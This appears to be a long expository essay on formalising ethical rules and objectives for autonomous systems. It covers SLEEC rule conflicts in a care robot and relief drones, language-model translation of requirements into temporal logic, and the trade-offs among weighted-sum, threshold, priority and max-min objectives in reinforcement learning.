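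SLEEC rules use guards and defeaters to take account of context. The call centre in Gradient Institute's example had a written rule against bill extensions, which its staff quietly broke for a bereaved pensioner. In SLEEC, the company could make this exception official by writing "when ExtensionRequest then Refuse unless recentBereavement then GrantExtension". But the exception would cover only the one kind of hardship that somebody had anticipated, and it would work only if the system had some way to learn of the bereavement.

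### A fall, a fire and a person who cannot answer

Two more of the robot's rules concern emergencies.

| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | SmokeDetectorAlarm | CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes | |
| R3 | HumanOnFloor | CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes | the user does not assent, in which case no call for 4 minutes |

The rules can conflict even though each is sensible on its own. Suppose the user falls, refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later. R2 requires a call by the third minute after the fall, but R3 forbids a call until the fourth, so the robot must break one of the rules.

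Calinescu and colleagues give the length of this ban as four minutes in the rule and three in their discussion of it. With a four-minute ban, the clash is unavoidable if the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall. If the alarm sounds at minute three, the robot has until minute five to call, so it can wait for the ban to end at minute four. With a three-minute ban, the clash is unavoidable only if the alarm sounds within one minute of the fall. The paper describes the clash as arising whenever the alarm follows within three minutes, which is too broad for either length. The conflict is still real, and few people would want a robot to delay a call about a kitchen fire until a ban ends.

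The paper's repair cuts the ban to one minute. If the fall comes first, the robot has at least a minute in which it may report the fire. If the alarm comes first, a robot that waits more than a minute to call could still face conflicting rules when the user falls, so the repair relies on the robot calling promptly.

Shortening the ban also means that a conscious user who refuses help is guaranteed only one minute without a call, instead of four. Calinescu and colleagues mention that in the running robot a fire alarm takes priority over a refusal. That would resolve the conflict without shortening the ban, but the priority doesn't appear in the written rules, so anyone who checked only those would miss it.

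R3 also fails when the user is unconscious. She cannot assent, so the robot must treat her as if she had refused. The rule forbids the call when she needs it most and never requires one afterwards. In the repaired rule, R3′, the one-minute ban applies only if the user is responsive and does not assent. The robot therefore needs a new way to check responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether anyone answers. A user who has hit her head and insists that she is fine still counts as responsive, so the ban still applies.

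### Four faults and the tools that find them

The clash and the unconscious user illustrate two different faults, and Calinescu and colleagues define two more. The mealtime and five-minute examples below follow from the definitions but are not theirs.

| Fault | Meaning | Example | Tools that find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | No robot could always obey both rules | The fall and the fire | SLEEC-TK, LEGOS-SLEEC |
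| Redundancy | Obeying one rule always means obeying the other | A rule allowing five minutes to report a fire, alongside R2 | SLEEC-TK, LEGOS-SLEEC |
| Insufficiency | The rules permit something the team considers unacceptable | A user who is busy at mealtimes never hears that it is time to eat | LEGOS-SLEEC |
| Over-restrictiveness | The rules prevent something the system must be able to do | The robot cannot call help for an unconscious user | LEGOS-SLEEC |

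The mealtime problem arises because R1 lets the robot postpone its reminder, but no rule requires the robot to give it later. This could matter a great deal to someone with a poor memory.

SLEEC-TK checks rules in pairs. It converts them into a mathematical description of events and clock ticks, and a program called FDR explores the sequences the description allows. LEGOS-SLEEC converts all the rules into one logical problem and searches for histories that satisfy it, so it can also find faults that involve three or more rules.

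To check for insufficiency, the team gives LEGOS-SLEEC a list of "concerns", behaviours the system must avoid. If a history can satisfy every rule and still include a concern, the rules are insufficient. To check for over-restrictiveness, the team lists functions the system must keep. If any of these functions cannot occur in a history that satisfies the rules, the rules are too strict. The tool reports in SLEEC which rules are responsible, so people who don't read formal logic can discuss the result.

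### Two rules for the drones

Suppose the relief team writes one rule for "quickly" and one for "without endangering anyone". A drone can hover for only three minutes before it has to turn back, and a falling parcel could injure someone.

```
D1  when ArriveAtDropPoint and urgentParcel
    then ReleaseParcel within 3 minutes
D2  when PersonAtDropPoint
    then not ReleaseParcel within 5 minutes
```

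If the camera spots someone at the drop point one minute before the drone arrives, D2 forbids a release until four minutes after arrival, but D1 requires one within three minutes of arrival. The drone cannot satisfy both rules if someone appears during the last two minutes of its approach. This will happen often, because people who need medicine will gather where they expect the drone.

An obvious repair is to add "unless dropPointOccupied then DivertToClinic" to D1. But the person might walk away before the drone arrives. The drop point is then empty, so the defeater does not apply, yet D2's ban still has several minutes to run. The defeater depends on what is true now, whereas the ban depends on what happened earlier. A measure that covers the same five minutes as the ban closes the gap:

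```
D1′ when ArriveAtDropPoint and urgentParcel
    then ReleaseParcel within 3 minutes
    unless personSeenInLast5Minutes then DivertToClinic
```

D1′ and D2 are compatible as long as a drone that finds a clear drop point releases its parcel promptly. However, the repair assumes there is a clinic with someone to receive the parcel. If only North has a working clinic, the repaired rule will work much worse for patients in South, even though it mentions neither district.

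The rules are also insufficient. They apply only once a drone arrives or a person appears, so a fleet that never took off would obey both. LEGOS-SLEEC could detect this gap if the team listed "an urgent patient waits all day" as a concern. The team might then add a rule that a drone must leave within an hour of every urgent request. But if the 80 urgent patients in the two districts all asked in the same hour and the fleet could make only 30 flights an hour, it would break the new rule at least 50 times. A consistency check would miss this problem unless the model included the size of the fleet.

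### Deriving rules from goals

Teams that write rules one by one can lose track of why each rule exists. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from a goal model, which links what a system should achieve to the tasks that achieve it. Its example is a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's vital signs. Some of the network's goals concern health monitoring, some concern adapting to change, and some, such as obtaining consent, express values.

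Software generates SLEEC rules for each task from templates. One template starts the task when its trigger occurs, another sets its deadline, a third records success or reports failure, and a fourth blocks the task if an obstacle arises. Because the rules come from the model, the team can trace a conflict between two rules back to the values involved.

Silva Junior and colleagues ran LEGOS-SLEEC on the result and found a conflict over consent. If a patient switched from full to partial monitoring during outdoor tracking, one rule forbade the tracking, while another required it to proceed within 300 seconds of starting. They call this a situational conflict because the rules clash only in certain circumstances. In a vacuous conflict, by contrast, a rule's trigger can never occur without breaking some rule.

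Two requirements experts and the system's engineer then met to resolve the conflict. The engineer objected that switching off the sensors would defeat the system's main purpose. The group agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits it, and they dropped the requirement that restricted outdoor tracking. This removed the contradiction, but no patient took part. The sensors still collect data that the patient may not have wanted anyone to collect. The engineers' priorities replaced the patient's, which is one meaning of "bias". One session with three specialists shows that the tool can find a real conflict, but it is much less clear whether it helps people reach good settlements.

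The study also contains a mismatch between the wording of a goal and its formula. The consent goal is to monitor only the vital signs that the patient has authorised, but the formula forbids unauthorised monitoring only when consent is "full". Read literally, the formula does not protect a patient who has consented to partial monitoring, although other rules may. Consistency checking would not detect this mismatch because the formula creates no contradiction, so a person has to compare the formula with the wording.

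### Checking mission orders before launch

Brutzman and colleagues check whole missions instead of individual rules. They describe a mission as a chart of goals, each ending in success, failure or an imminent breach of a constraint. The orders specify which goal follows each outcome. For example, an underwater vehicle that is about to come too close to a ship might abandon its search and go to a meeting point, whereas one with a broken engine might have to abort the mission. Imminent breaches have their own branch because a commander will often want a different response to them than to failures.

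The team then expresses the chart in an ontology, a formal description of what a mission can contain and how its parts can relate. Reasoning software can use the ontology to reject faulty orders before launch, such as those that give a vehicle a goal it cannot carry out or a constraint whose breach it cannot detect. If the drones had no cameras, for example, the software could reject an order to avoid dropping parcels on people.

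According to Brutzman and colleagues, the ontology can also support a proof that no possible run of the mission breaks a constraint. The model leaves out what the constraints mean and which conditions signal a coming breach, so developers have to describe those separately. The proof also assumes that the mission's planners have already resolved any conflicts between ethical priorities. It can therefore show that the orders are consistent with one another, but not that a drone will correctly recognise what is in front of it, such as a child standing in shadow.

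The ontology language, OWL, causes a subtler difficulty because it treats anything the orders leave out as unknown rather than false. If every mission must have a supervisor and the orders name none, the software may infer that an unnamed supervisor exists and report no error. It may also infer that two names refer to the same thing. Brutzman and colleagues were exploring another language to avoid these problems.

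This work is part of the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* project, which aims to give commanders confidence that unmanned systems "will do what they are told to do" and nothing forbidden. The aim is worthwhile, but commanders need another basis for confidence that their orders express what they meant.

### How well language models write formulas

Few nurses or relief coordinators can write temporal logic, so researchers have tried to automate the translation. NASA's tool FRET does this with fixed rules rather than a language model. Engineers write each requirement in restricted English, with slots for the condition, component, timing and response, and FRET converts it to temporal logic. Writers must make choices that ordinary English lets them avoid, such as whether a requirement applies "upon" a storm warning, meaning once, when the warning begins, or "whenever"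 there is one, meaning at every moment the warning lasts.

Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, extended FRET to requirements that involve probabilities. The new version could express 334 of the 391 requirements they collected (85%), including all 21 from an aviation company, although confirming what those 21 meant took about 30 hours of discussion. One of them asks for a detector that spots runway intrusions with a probability "greater than 0.99%". A literal translation would have been dangerous, because it would allow the detector to miss 99 intrusions out of 100. Whoever wrote the formal version evidently knew what the company wanted, since it requires a probability greater than 0.9999.

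Language models can translate requirements written in ordinary English into formal logic. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested six models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 requirements from real specification documents. Each model translated each requirement five times, and the researchers judged the resulting 450 formulas by hand. The models translated most of the requirements almost perfectly but had persistent trouble with two. The regularity of a requirement's structure mattered more than the difficulty rating the researchers had given it.

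One of their measures, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If c of n sampled attempts were correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose a model got two of its five attempts right. Then pass@1 is 40%, but pass@3 is 1 − 1/10, or 90%. The higher figure is useful only to someone who can tell which of the three formulas is correct, and the people who most need the translation usually can't. Newcomb and Ochoa also measured how often a model repeated the same formula, but a model that makes the same mistake five times is perfectly consistent.

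Long documents seem to be harder. Moore, Saha and Farooque (2026), in *A Pilot Benchmark for NL-to-FOL Translation in Planetary Exploration*, collected 11 descriptions of NASA mission phases, averaging 258 words, and translated them by hand into first-order logic, which describes objects and the relations between them. Five language models given the same descriptions lost the order of events, left out details that came late in the text, and invented relations that were not there. One kept bringing in unrelated space topics such as the Hubble telescope. The study is useful for identifying errors to look for, but it provides little evidence of how often current frontier models make them, because it reports no scores and the models it tested were small and already old, with at most about nine billion parameters.

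Schön and colleagues restrict what the model can produce. Their translator answers questions such as "Must the robot never go to a certain place?", and a fixed program assembles the formula from the answers, so the result is always valid notation. In a test with instructions for a mine rover, the translator made 3.6 times fewer errors than the best fine-tuned language model tested, and used about a tenth of the time and energy. Without fine-tuning, they report, only large cloud-based models were accurate enough to use, and a robot in a flood may have no connection to the cloud. The translator cannot express a requirement that its fixed list of questions does not cover, so they built another version that assembles nested formulas piece by piece.

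It may also help to have a language model write restricted English first and let fixed rules translate it into formulas. Mavridou and colleagues found this more accurate in one of their own projects, and they cite another study in which such intermediate steps raised correctness by 18–43%. The coordinator can also read the restricted English. She could then look at concrete cases, much as TiCoder's users did with programs. She would probably spot a problem that she could not have found in a formula if she were asked whether a drone should take insulin home because somebody walked across the drop point four minutes earlier.

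### When to stop adding rules

Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that no set of rules can cover what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. Calinescu and colleagues cite the remark as a reason to doubt that a team can ever know its rules are sufficient. Turing's example was a faulty traffic light that shows red and green at once. Stopping might seem safest, he added, but that decision could cause another difficulty later. The fall and the fire followed this pattern. Each signal had its own rule, but nobody had planned for both together, and the repair weakened the user's right to refuse. Turing accepted that no rulebook governs people's conduct, but he rejected the argument that people therefore cannot be machines.

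An insufficiency check can rule out more than Turing's remark might suggest. If it succeeds, no sequence of events in the model can obey all the rules and still produce one of the listed concerns. This includes sequences the team would never have thought of and testers might not try in years.

But the check depends on the list of concerns and the model. If nobody lists spoiled medicine as a concern, the drones' rules can pass even though every vial of insulin arrives too warm to use. If the model has no event for a parcel landing in water, the software cannot check for that. The check also assumes the measures are accurate, so it would not reveal that the care robot mistakes a voice on television for the user's reply. Some concerns, such as not making frightened people scramble for parcels, are hard to state as events.

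Teams can add a defeater for each problem they discover, but each new defeater might conflict with the existing rules. A set of 20 rules has 190 pairs to compare, and a set of 40 has 780. Software can easily compare that many, but people have to resolve the conflicts it finds. Calinescu and colleagues call for formal criteria for when to stop adding defeaters, which they list as an open problem.

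Until such criteria exist, a team can at least decide what the system should do when no rule applies. The care robot might call a human operator. A drone might return to base, which is safe for people below but leaves a patient without insulin. It might instead hover while it contacts the coordinator, but this uses up its three minutes. The default is itself a norm, and the residents have as much reason to be consulted about it as about the rules.

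## Choosing the form of the objective: weights, limits or priorities

The drones could obey every rule about drop points under plan A, B or C, so the fleet needs an objective function to choose between the plans. "Abandon no community" has to be expressed mathematically in that function. Engineers could add up the two districts' outcomes with a weight on each, set a minimum for each district, rank one consideration strictly above another, or judge each plan only by the district that does worse. The choice affects how much one district may lose so that the other can gain.

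### Scoring the three plans

Let N be the share of patients served in North and S the share in South. A weighted sum gives North a weight w between 0 and 1, and South the remainder:

score = wN + (1 − w)S

Plan A, which serves 90% of North and 10% of South, scores 0.9w + 0.1(1 − w), or 0.1 + 0.8w. Plan C serves 10% of North and 90% of South, so it scores 0.9 − 0.8w. Plan B scores 0.45 whatever the weight. If the districts count equally (w = 0.5), A and C both score 0.5. A scores more than 0.5 if w is higher, and C does if w is lower, so no weighting selects B.

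Each plan can be plotted as a point on a graph, with North's share on one axis and South's on the other. The line from A to C passes through (0.5, 0.5), and B lies just inside it at (0.45, 0.45). A weighted sum can only select points on the outer edge of the convex hull of the possible results, which here is that line. Although neither A nor C serves both districts better than B, no weights select B. Even if B reached 51% of each district, only weights between 0.4875 and 0.5125 would select it.

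Scalarisation is any method of combining several objectives into one number. The most common method is the weighted sum, which the table compares with the alternatives.

| Form | Rule for the drones | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Maximise wN + (1 − w)S | A or C |
| Threshold constraint | Maximise people served, provided N ≥ 0.4 and S ≥ 0.4 | B |
| Strict priority (lexicographic order) | Maximise N, and use S only to break ties | A |
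| Max-min | Maximise the smaller of N and S | B |

The result of a strict priority order depends on which objective comes first. Few people would put North first, but the coordinator might put urgent patients first and the total served second. All three plans can reach the 40 urgent patients in each district, so the total served would decide between them, and A and C would tie. If the share served in the worse-off district came first, B would win.

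### What each form assumes about trades

A weighted sum sets a fixed rate of exchange. With w = 0.6, South must gain 1.5 percentage points to make up for each point North loses, whether South is at 90% or at 1%. This suits things people trade at a steady rate, such as fuel and wages, but it is a poor way to handle the abandonment of a district, because most people would mind a fall from 10% to nothing far more than a fall from 90% to 80%.

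No gain elsewhere can make up for missing a floor, even narrowly, and a plan gets no credit for exceeding it. If a fourth plan served 95% of North and 39% of South, a 40% floor would reject it in favour of B, even though it would reach 220 more people and only South would be worse off, by six percentage points. A floor can also be impossible to meet. No plan serves 50% of each district, so with a 50% floor the engineers would have to decide in advance what the fleet should do when no plan meets it.

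Under a strict priority, no gain in a lower objective can make up for even the smallest loss in a higher one. Options rarely tie exactly on the higher objective when software measures it to several decimal places, so the lower objectives may never affect the choice. Designers often allow a small tolerance for this reason, but they then have to choose its size.

Max-min always selects the plan with the higher coverage in its worse-served district. Suppose one plan serves 46% of each district and another serves 80% of North and 45% of South. Max-min selects the first, which reaches five more people in South but 170 fewer in North. Someone who thinks the districts have equal claims to help might still find that choice hard to defend.

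Computer scientists have built versions of the max-min principle, made famous by the philosopher John Rawls, into learning agents. *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Woodgate, 2025) summarises simulations in which agents harvest berries. Societies whose agents prioritised the least well-off were fairer and had higher social welfare than those whose agents did not. In a later study, agents that combined several ethical principles produced fairer and more sustainable societies than agents that followed just one. Woodgate acknowledges that the scenarios are abstract, so the results are limited evidence of how max-min would work in a flood. They suggest that max-min may work better alongside other principles, which could limit sacrifices like that of the 170 patients in North.

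*Ethics Assurance in Swarm Engineering* (2026), a preprint about drones that scare birds away from runways, describes a convention that helps with the choice. Hard constraints represent what a system must or must not do, while objectives and soft constraints represent what it ought to do. "Without endangering anyone" would then be a constraint and "quickly" an objective. "Abandon no community" also sounds like a constraint, but only the coordinator can confirm that.

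### Solving and checking each form

Weighted sums are popular partly because they are easy to solve. They produce a single reward, which any standard reinforcement learning method can maximise. With only three plans, the other forms are just as easy, since software can discard the plans that break a limit or compare the worst districts directly. Those forms become harder to solve when a system has to learn its policy by trial and error.

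For a constraint, a common method is to subtract a penalty λ for each violation and adjust the penalty during training:

new λ = old λ + η × (average violations − permitted violations)

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises while the system breaks the limit too often and falls, though never below zero, when the system has room to spare. For a strict priority, the software optimises the top objective, keeps only the policies that do best on it, and then optimises the next objective among those. For max-min, it can look for the largest number t such that N ≥ t and S ≥ t.

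Learning methods often need a function without sharp corners, so engineers may replace the minimum with a smooth approximation. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives one whose strictness depends on a number α. It equals the average at α = 0 and approaches the minimum as α grows. For the drones, α = 1 gives plan A about 0.35 and plan B 0.45, so even a mild preference for the worse-off district is enough to select B.

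A threshold is usually the easiest form for an assessor to check. She counts the patients served in each district and compares the shares with 40%, and she doesn't need to know what else the fleet could have done. To confirm that a plan is the best by max-min, she would have to rule out every alternative, including one that serves 46% of each district. Weights are even harder to judge from results. Plan A is consistent with any w from 0.5 to 1, and she can't tell from a single delivery record that the weight was wrong. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends keeping a separate reward for each value and choosing policies that meet minimum thresholds, partly because this makes the trade-offs explicit and auditable.

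### Tossing a coin between two districts

Suppose the coordinator tosses a coin and flies plan A if it lands heads and plan C if it lands tails. Each district can expect 50% of its patients to receive medicine, compared with 45% under plan B. If the fleet chooses patients at random within each district, each patient also has a 50% chance instead of 45%. Before the toss, everyone therefore has reason to prefer the coin toss to plan B, even though it will leave one district with medicine for 90% of its patients and the other with medicine for only 10%.

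Whether this is fair depends on whether fairness concerns people's chances or their results. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued that chances matter. If two people have an equal claim on something that can't be divided, tossing a coin seems fairer than handing it to one of them, even though one person gets nothing either way. But the drones' deliveries can be divided, and plan B divides them. The order to abandon no community also seems to be about what happens to the communities, and if South lost the toss, it would still have 450 patients without medicine.

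The mathematics has to reflect this choice. The coin toss scores 0.5 and beats B if engineers apply max-min to average shares, but scores 0.1 and loses if they take the minimum in each run and then average. The toss also satisfies a 40% floor on average but breaks it in every run. The adjustable penalty λ normally enforces a limit on averages, so an engineer could add a 40% floor to the software and still get a fleet that nearly abandons one district each day.

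*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) tested the difference in Craftax, a survival game. In one test, killing harmless animals such as cows was an easy way to get food but counted as a violation. One type of agent earned full credit for its points in a game until it exceeded the permitted number of kills, and almost none after that. The researchers compared it with agents trained using fixed penalties, weights or a limit on average violations.

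The four methods were indistinguishable on averages alone. But among agents with similar average scores, the one judged game by game killed more than one animal in 0.4% of about 2,400 games, compared with 1.3% for an agent limited to an average of half a kill per game and 13.8% for a weighted agent that scored slightly higher. In another test, on cutting too much wood, the agent judged game by game committed more than one violation in 10% of games, compared with 55% for the agent with an average limit. The study used one game and three training runs per setting, so the size of these gaps may not carry over to other systems. It is less doubtful that such gaps can exist, since the coin toss shows this with simple arithmetic.

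Engineers also have to decide what counts as one run. If the flood lasts two days, the fleet could fly A on the first and C on the second. Assuming the same conditions on both days and no repeat deliveries, this would reach all 1,000 patients, while flying B twice would reach 900. A daily floor would rule out flying A then C, but a floor applied over each two-day period would allow it. That schedule seems better as long as the urgent patients come first each day and the others can wait.

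### What a single reward can express

Reinforcement learning normally uses a reward that is scalar, meaning it is a single number, and Markovian, meaning it depends only on the current situation and the action taken in it. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps several rewards separate. Vamplew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, propose it as a tool for aligning AI with people whose values differ. Skalse and Abate asked when designers can replace several rewards with one without losing anything.

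Their answer depends on a demanding definition of a task as a ranking of all possible policies from worst to best. A reward expresses the task only if it produces the same ranking. They chose this definition because learning systems rarely find the best policy in a complicated environment. A system may end up with only the tenth-best policy, so the reward has to rank the poorer policies correctly too.

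Their Theorem 1 states that if any scalar, Markovian reward reproduces the ranking, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does so as well:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

A policy's expected total reward is found by multiplying how often it takes each action in each situation by the reward for doing so, then adding up the results. Each objective is therefore a linear function of those frequencies. A single reward that ranks policies purely by their scores on the objectives must also be linear in those scores, which makes it a weighted sum. Skalse and Abate compare this to the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that, under certain conditions, a group's welfare must be a weighted sum of its members' welfare.

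The theorem rules out the other three forms in the table, along with an objective that counts how many of several thresholds a policy meets. All four have exceptions, but these are cases where the form makes no real difference:

- A strict priority reduces to one reward if the objectives below the top one never affect the ranking.
- Max-min does so if the same objective always has the lowest score.
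- A threshold does so if every policy meets it, if none can exceed it, or if both rewards rank policies identically.
- Counting thresholds does so if no policy can change the count.

Skalse and Abate define these forms on average scores, so their version of max-min would rank the coin toss above B. But if we judge each run separately, the value of a delivery depends on earlier ones. A parcel for South raises the minimum only if South is behind, and a reward that does not depend on past deliveries cannot reflect this.

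Engineers can get round this by letting the system observe a running count of deliveries and rewarding it after each step for the change in its overall score. A parcel delivered to South earns a reward of 1/500 if South is behind, and nothing otherwise. Singh and colleagues trained their game-by-game agent this way. The rewards add up exactly to the intended score only if later ones count as much as earlier ones. The usual practice of discounting later rewards shifted the team's results by up to three or four points, against a typical score of about 34.

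### Caution and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate found similar limits for two other kinds of task, one of which is avoiding risk. A cautious person might prefer a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually represent this preference with a curve on which each extra unit of reward counts for less than the one before. Building the curve into the reward itself would be convenient.

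Their Theorem 2 shows that this generally fails. If two rewards rank every conceivable history in the same order, their totals can differ only by a scale factor and a constant, so the curve has to be a straight line. The proof assumes that a reward keeps at least half its value with each step of delay, as it does in nearly all practical systems. There is an exception for environments where each situation reveals the whole history behind it, but designers could use it only if they knew the environment in detail.

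The other kind of task concerns what a system could do. The instruction "always be able to return to base" requires a drone to keep enough charge to return, whether or not it does. If the engineers know the winds and distances, they can list every situation from which return is impossible and penalise each one, but the list will be wrong when the wind changes. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can express any such task in one known environment, but that none can express it in all environments unless the environment makes no real difference to the task.

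Reinforcement learning can still address such tasks. Specialised methods exist for strict priorities, constraints, risk and some tasks that involve keeping options open. Skalse and Abate also sketch more general methods, but had not built or tested them.

### The case for a single reward

Skalse and Abate also discuss a weaker definition, in which a task is one desired policy and a reward expresses it if that policy scores highest. The problem then nearly disappears, because designers can give 0 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other. This works for every policy that makes a definite choice in each situation and ignores the past, so a reward can make the fleet fly plan B. But the designers must already know that they want B, so optimisation doesn't help them choose a plan.

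Even this definition excludes some tasks. No scalar, Markovian reward can make a random mixture of actions the only best policy, because a mixture is never better than the best action in it. Such a reward might allow the coordinator's coin toss but could not require it.

The stronger definition may also be stricter than necessary, because a designer may not care how a reward ranks two terrible policies as long as both rank below the good ones. The weaker definition is enough for choosing from a list of three plans. But when a fleet learns its own routes and may not reach the best policy, the ranking of the policies just below the best matters a great deal.

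Michael Bowling and colleagues (2023) offer a more general defence in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. The hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward, is that everything people mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when this holds. A person's preferences must satisfy four conditions from classical decision theory:

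- They cover every pair of options.
- They never go in circles.
- They contain no sudden jumps, so a small enough chance of a bad result can always be worth taking.
- They do not change when both options gain the same chance of some third result.

A further condition concerns time. Roughly, what has already happened must not alter how the person ranks what could still happen.

The two views of the coin toss break different conditions. Someone who thinks A and C equally good but would rather toss a coin between them than choose either outright breaks the fourth condition, so no single reward can represent her view. Someone who cares only about the worse-off district's result in each run satisfies the first four conditions and breaks only the one about time, and keeping a running count of deliveries fixes that. The hypothesis is therefore much more compatible with concern for fair results than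 with concern for fair chances. Bowling and colleagues do not claim that people's goals always meet the conditions, and a strict priority fails the third.

### Weights that guarantee ethical behaviour

Weights can enforce a strict priority, even though strict priorities don't reduce to weights. In 2021, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, divided an agent's reward into its own goal, penalties for breaking norms, and rewards for praiseworthy acts. They proved that with a large enough weight on the two ethical parts, every optimal policy puts ethics first and pursues the agent's own goal only as far as ethics allows.

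The proof relies on having a limited number of policies to consider. Any unethical policy scores lower than an ethical one once the ethical weight is high enough, so the designers need only find the highest weight that any of these policies requires and set the weight slightly above that. To find it, the algorithm computes the policies that are optimal for at least one ethical weight, picks out the ethical ones, and solves a set of inequalities.

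In one example, rubbish blocks an agent's path to its destination. The agent can throw the rubbish at another agent, move it without hitting anyone, or take the time to put it in a bin.

| Behaviour | Own goal | Norms | Praise | Best when the ethical weight is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws it at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | Below 0.24 |
| Moves it without hitting anyone | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
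| Puts it in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | Above 0.7 |

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues suggest a weight of 0.71. The guarantee covers only the best policy, not the ranking of the rest, so it doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate. But at 0.71, using the bin scores about 2.29 and merely avoiding the other agent scores 2.27, so an agent whose policy scores within 1% of the best could ignore the bin. According to *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), the method uses the smallest sufficient weight to interfere as little as possible with the agent's learning. A larger weight would give a wider margin and seems safer if the learning is imperfect.

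The guarantee also requires a finite environment and at least one policy that does as well as possible on norms and praise at the same time. Such a policy might not exist if the only way to reach an urgent patient, which earns praise, were to fly over a crowd, which breaks a norm. Someone must also write the ethical rewards beforehand, and the theorem does not show that they are the right ones.

The drone example shows why that last condition matters. No weighting of the two districts' shares selects B, but a weighted penalty can, once the engineers build the 40% floor into the reward. Suppose they subtract v whenever either district ends the day below 40%. If the districts count equally, A and C then score 0.5 − v and B still scores 0.45, so any penalty above 0.05 selects B. The coin toss also loses, because it incurs the penalty every time.

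In 2023, Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and others adapted the method to several agents learning together. Rodriguez-Soto, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) describe that version as suitable only for small problems, and propose another that uses deep learning. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, extend the method to handle several values in order of priority. Their agent learned to respect safety, comfort and achievement (its own goal), and it behaved differently when they changed the order.

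In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) welcome the separate rewards but object to the fixed order. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise may matter more than someone's welfare. They also object that the agent's own goal can rank above some ethical values, so the agent sometimes puts itself before morality by design. Designers could answer the first objection by making the order depend on the circumstances, perhaps through formal rules with "unless" clauses, but they would need to anticipate those circumstances.

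### Values that may not share a scale

Knoks and Slavkovik also raise a deeper doubt. Moral reasons come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, and they expect them to be more than "mere numbers, which can always be added up". Philosophers call two values incommensurable if no common scale measures both.

The philosopher Joseph Raz popularised a test that distinguishes this from an ordinary tie. Suppose the coordinator cannot say that either plan A or plan B is better. Someone then finds a way for A to reach ten more patients in North. If the plans had been exactly tied, A would now be better. If she still cannot say that either is better, they were not tied, and no pair of numbers can represent her view, because two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

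In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Peter Eckersley (2019) drew a practical conclusion from problems of this sort. He relied on proofs from population ethics that no ranking of populations can satisfy several strong moral intuitions at once. Derek Parfit's best-known puzzle illustrates the conflict. Adding people whose lives are worth living to a very happy population doesn't seem to make things worse. Evening out welfare across the enlarged population, while raising its average, seems to make things better. Yet the resulting large, moderately happy population can seem worse than the original. These judgements form a cycle, so no objective that gives each population a single numerical score can match them all.

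Eckersley argued that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should therefore not use an objective function in the strict sense. He suggested instead using rankings that leave some pairs of options undecided, or spreading probabilities over several complete rankings. He also proved that the impossibility results imply a minimum amount of uncertainty.

One reply is that the theorems show only that people's intuitions conflict. A designer could reject one of the intuitions and keep the function, as many utilitarians do when they accept that the larger population is better. This is consistent, but it imposes a disputed moral view on everyone the system affects. Eckersley's argument seems strongest where those people have not agreed to that view.

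Another reply is that the fleet has to do something, since even staying on the ground is a choice. If the coordinator keeps choosing B, an observer can write a function that scores B highest. That function would describe her choices, but it wouldn't show that she had measured the values on one scale, and it might not predict her choices if the numbers changed.

Decision theorists also warn that gaps in a ranking can lead an agent to make plain mistakes. If the coordinator has no preference between the improved A and B, or between B and the original A, she might swap the improved A for B and then B for the original A, ending up with a plan she knows is worse than the one she started with. She can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one she has already given up, but a machine that does the same has to keep a record of the options it gave up.

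A system that spreads probabilities over several rankings can still act as if it had only one. Suppose the engineers are completely unsure of the weight on North and treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the system maximises its average score over all these weights, it behaves exactly as if the weight were 0.5 and picks A or C. The uncertainty makes a difference only if the system uses it in another way, such as by asking the coordinator.

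A partial ranking can keep plan B as an option. Suppose one plan ranks above another only if it scores higher at every weight that people consider reasonable. If they accept any weight from 0 to 1, A does not beat B at weights below about 0.44, and C does not beat B at weights above about 0.56, so all three plans remain and the coordinator can choose B. But if people agree that the weight lies between 0.45 and 0.55, both A and C beat B throughout that range. Agreeing that the districts count about equally therefore rules out the plan that treats them equally, because a weight on each district's patients cannot express a wish for the districts to fare alike.

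Leaving a choice open also creates work for whoever has to make it. The coordinator can easily compare three plans, but software planning routes for a whole fleet might leave thousands unranked. She would then need to narrow them down, for example by setting a minimum for each district, before comparing the rest.

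## Choosing measures for goals that cannot be observed directly

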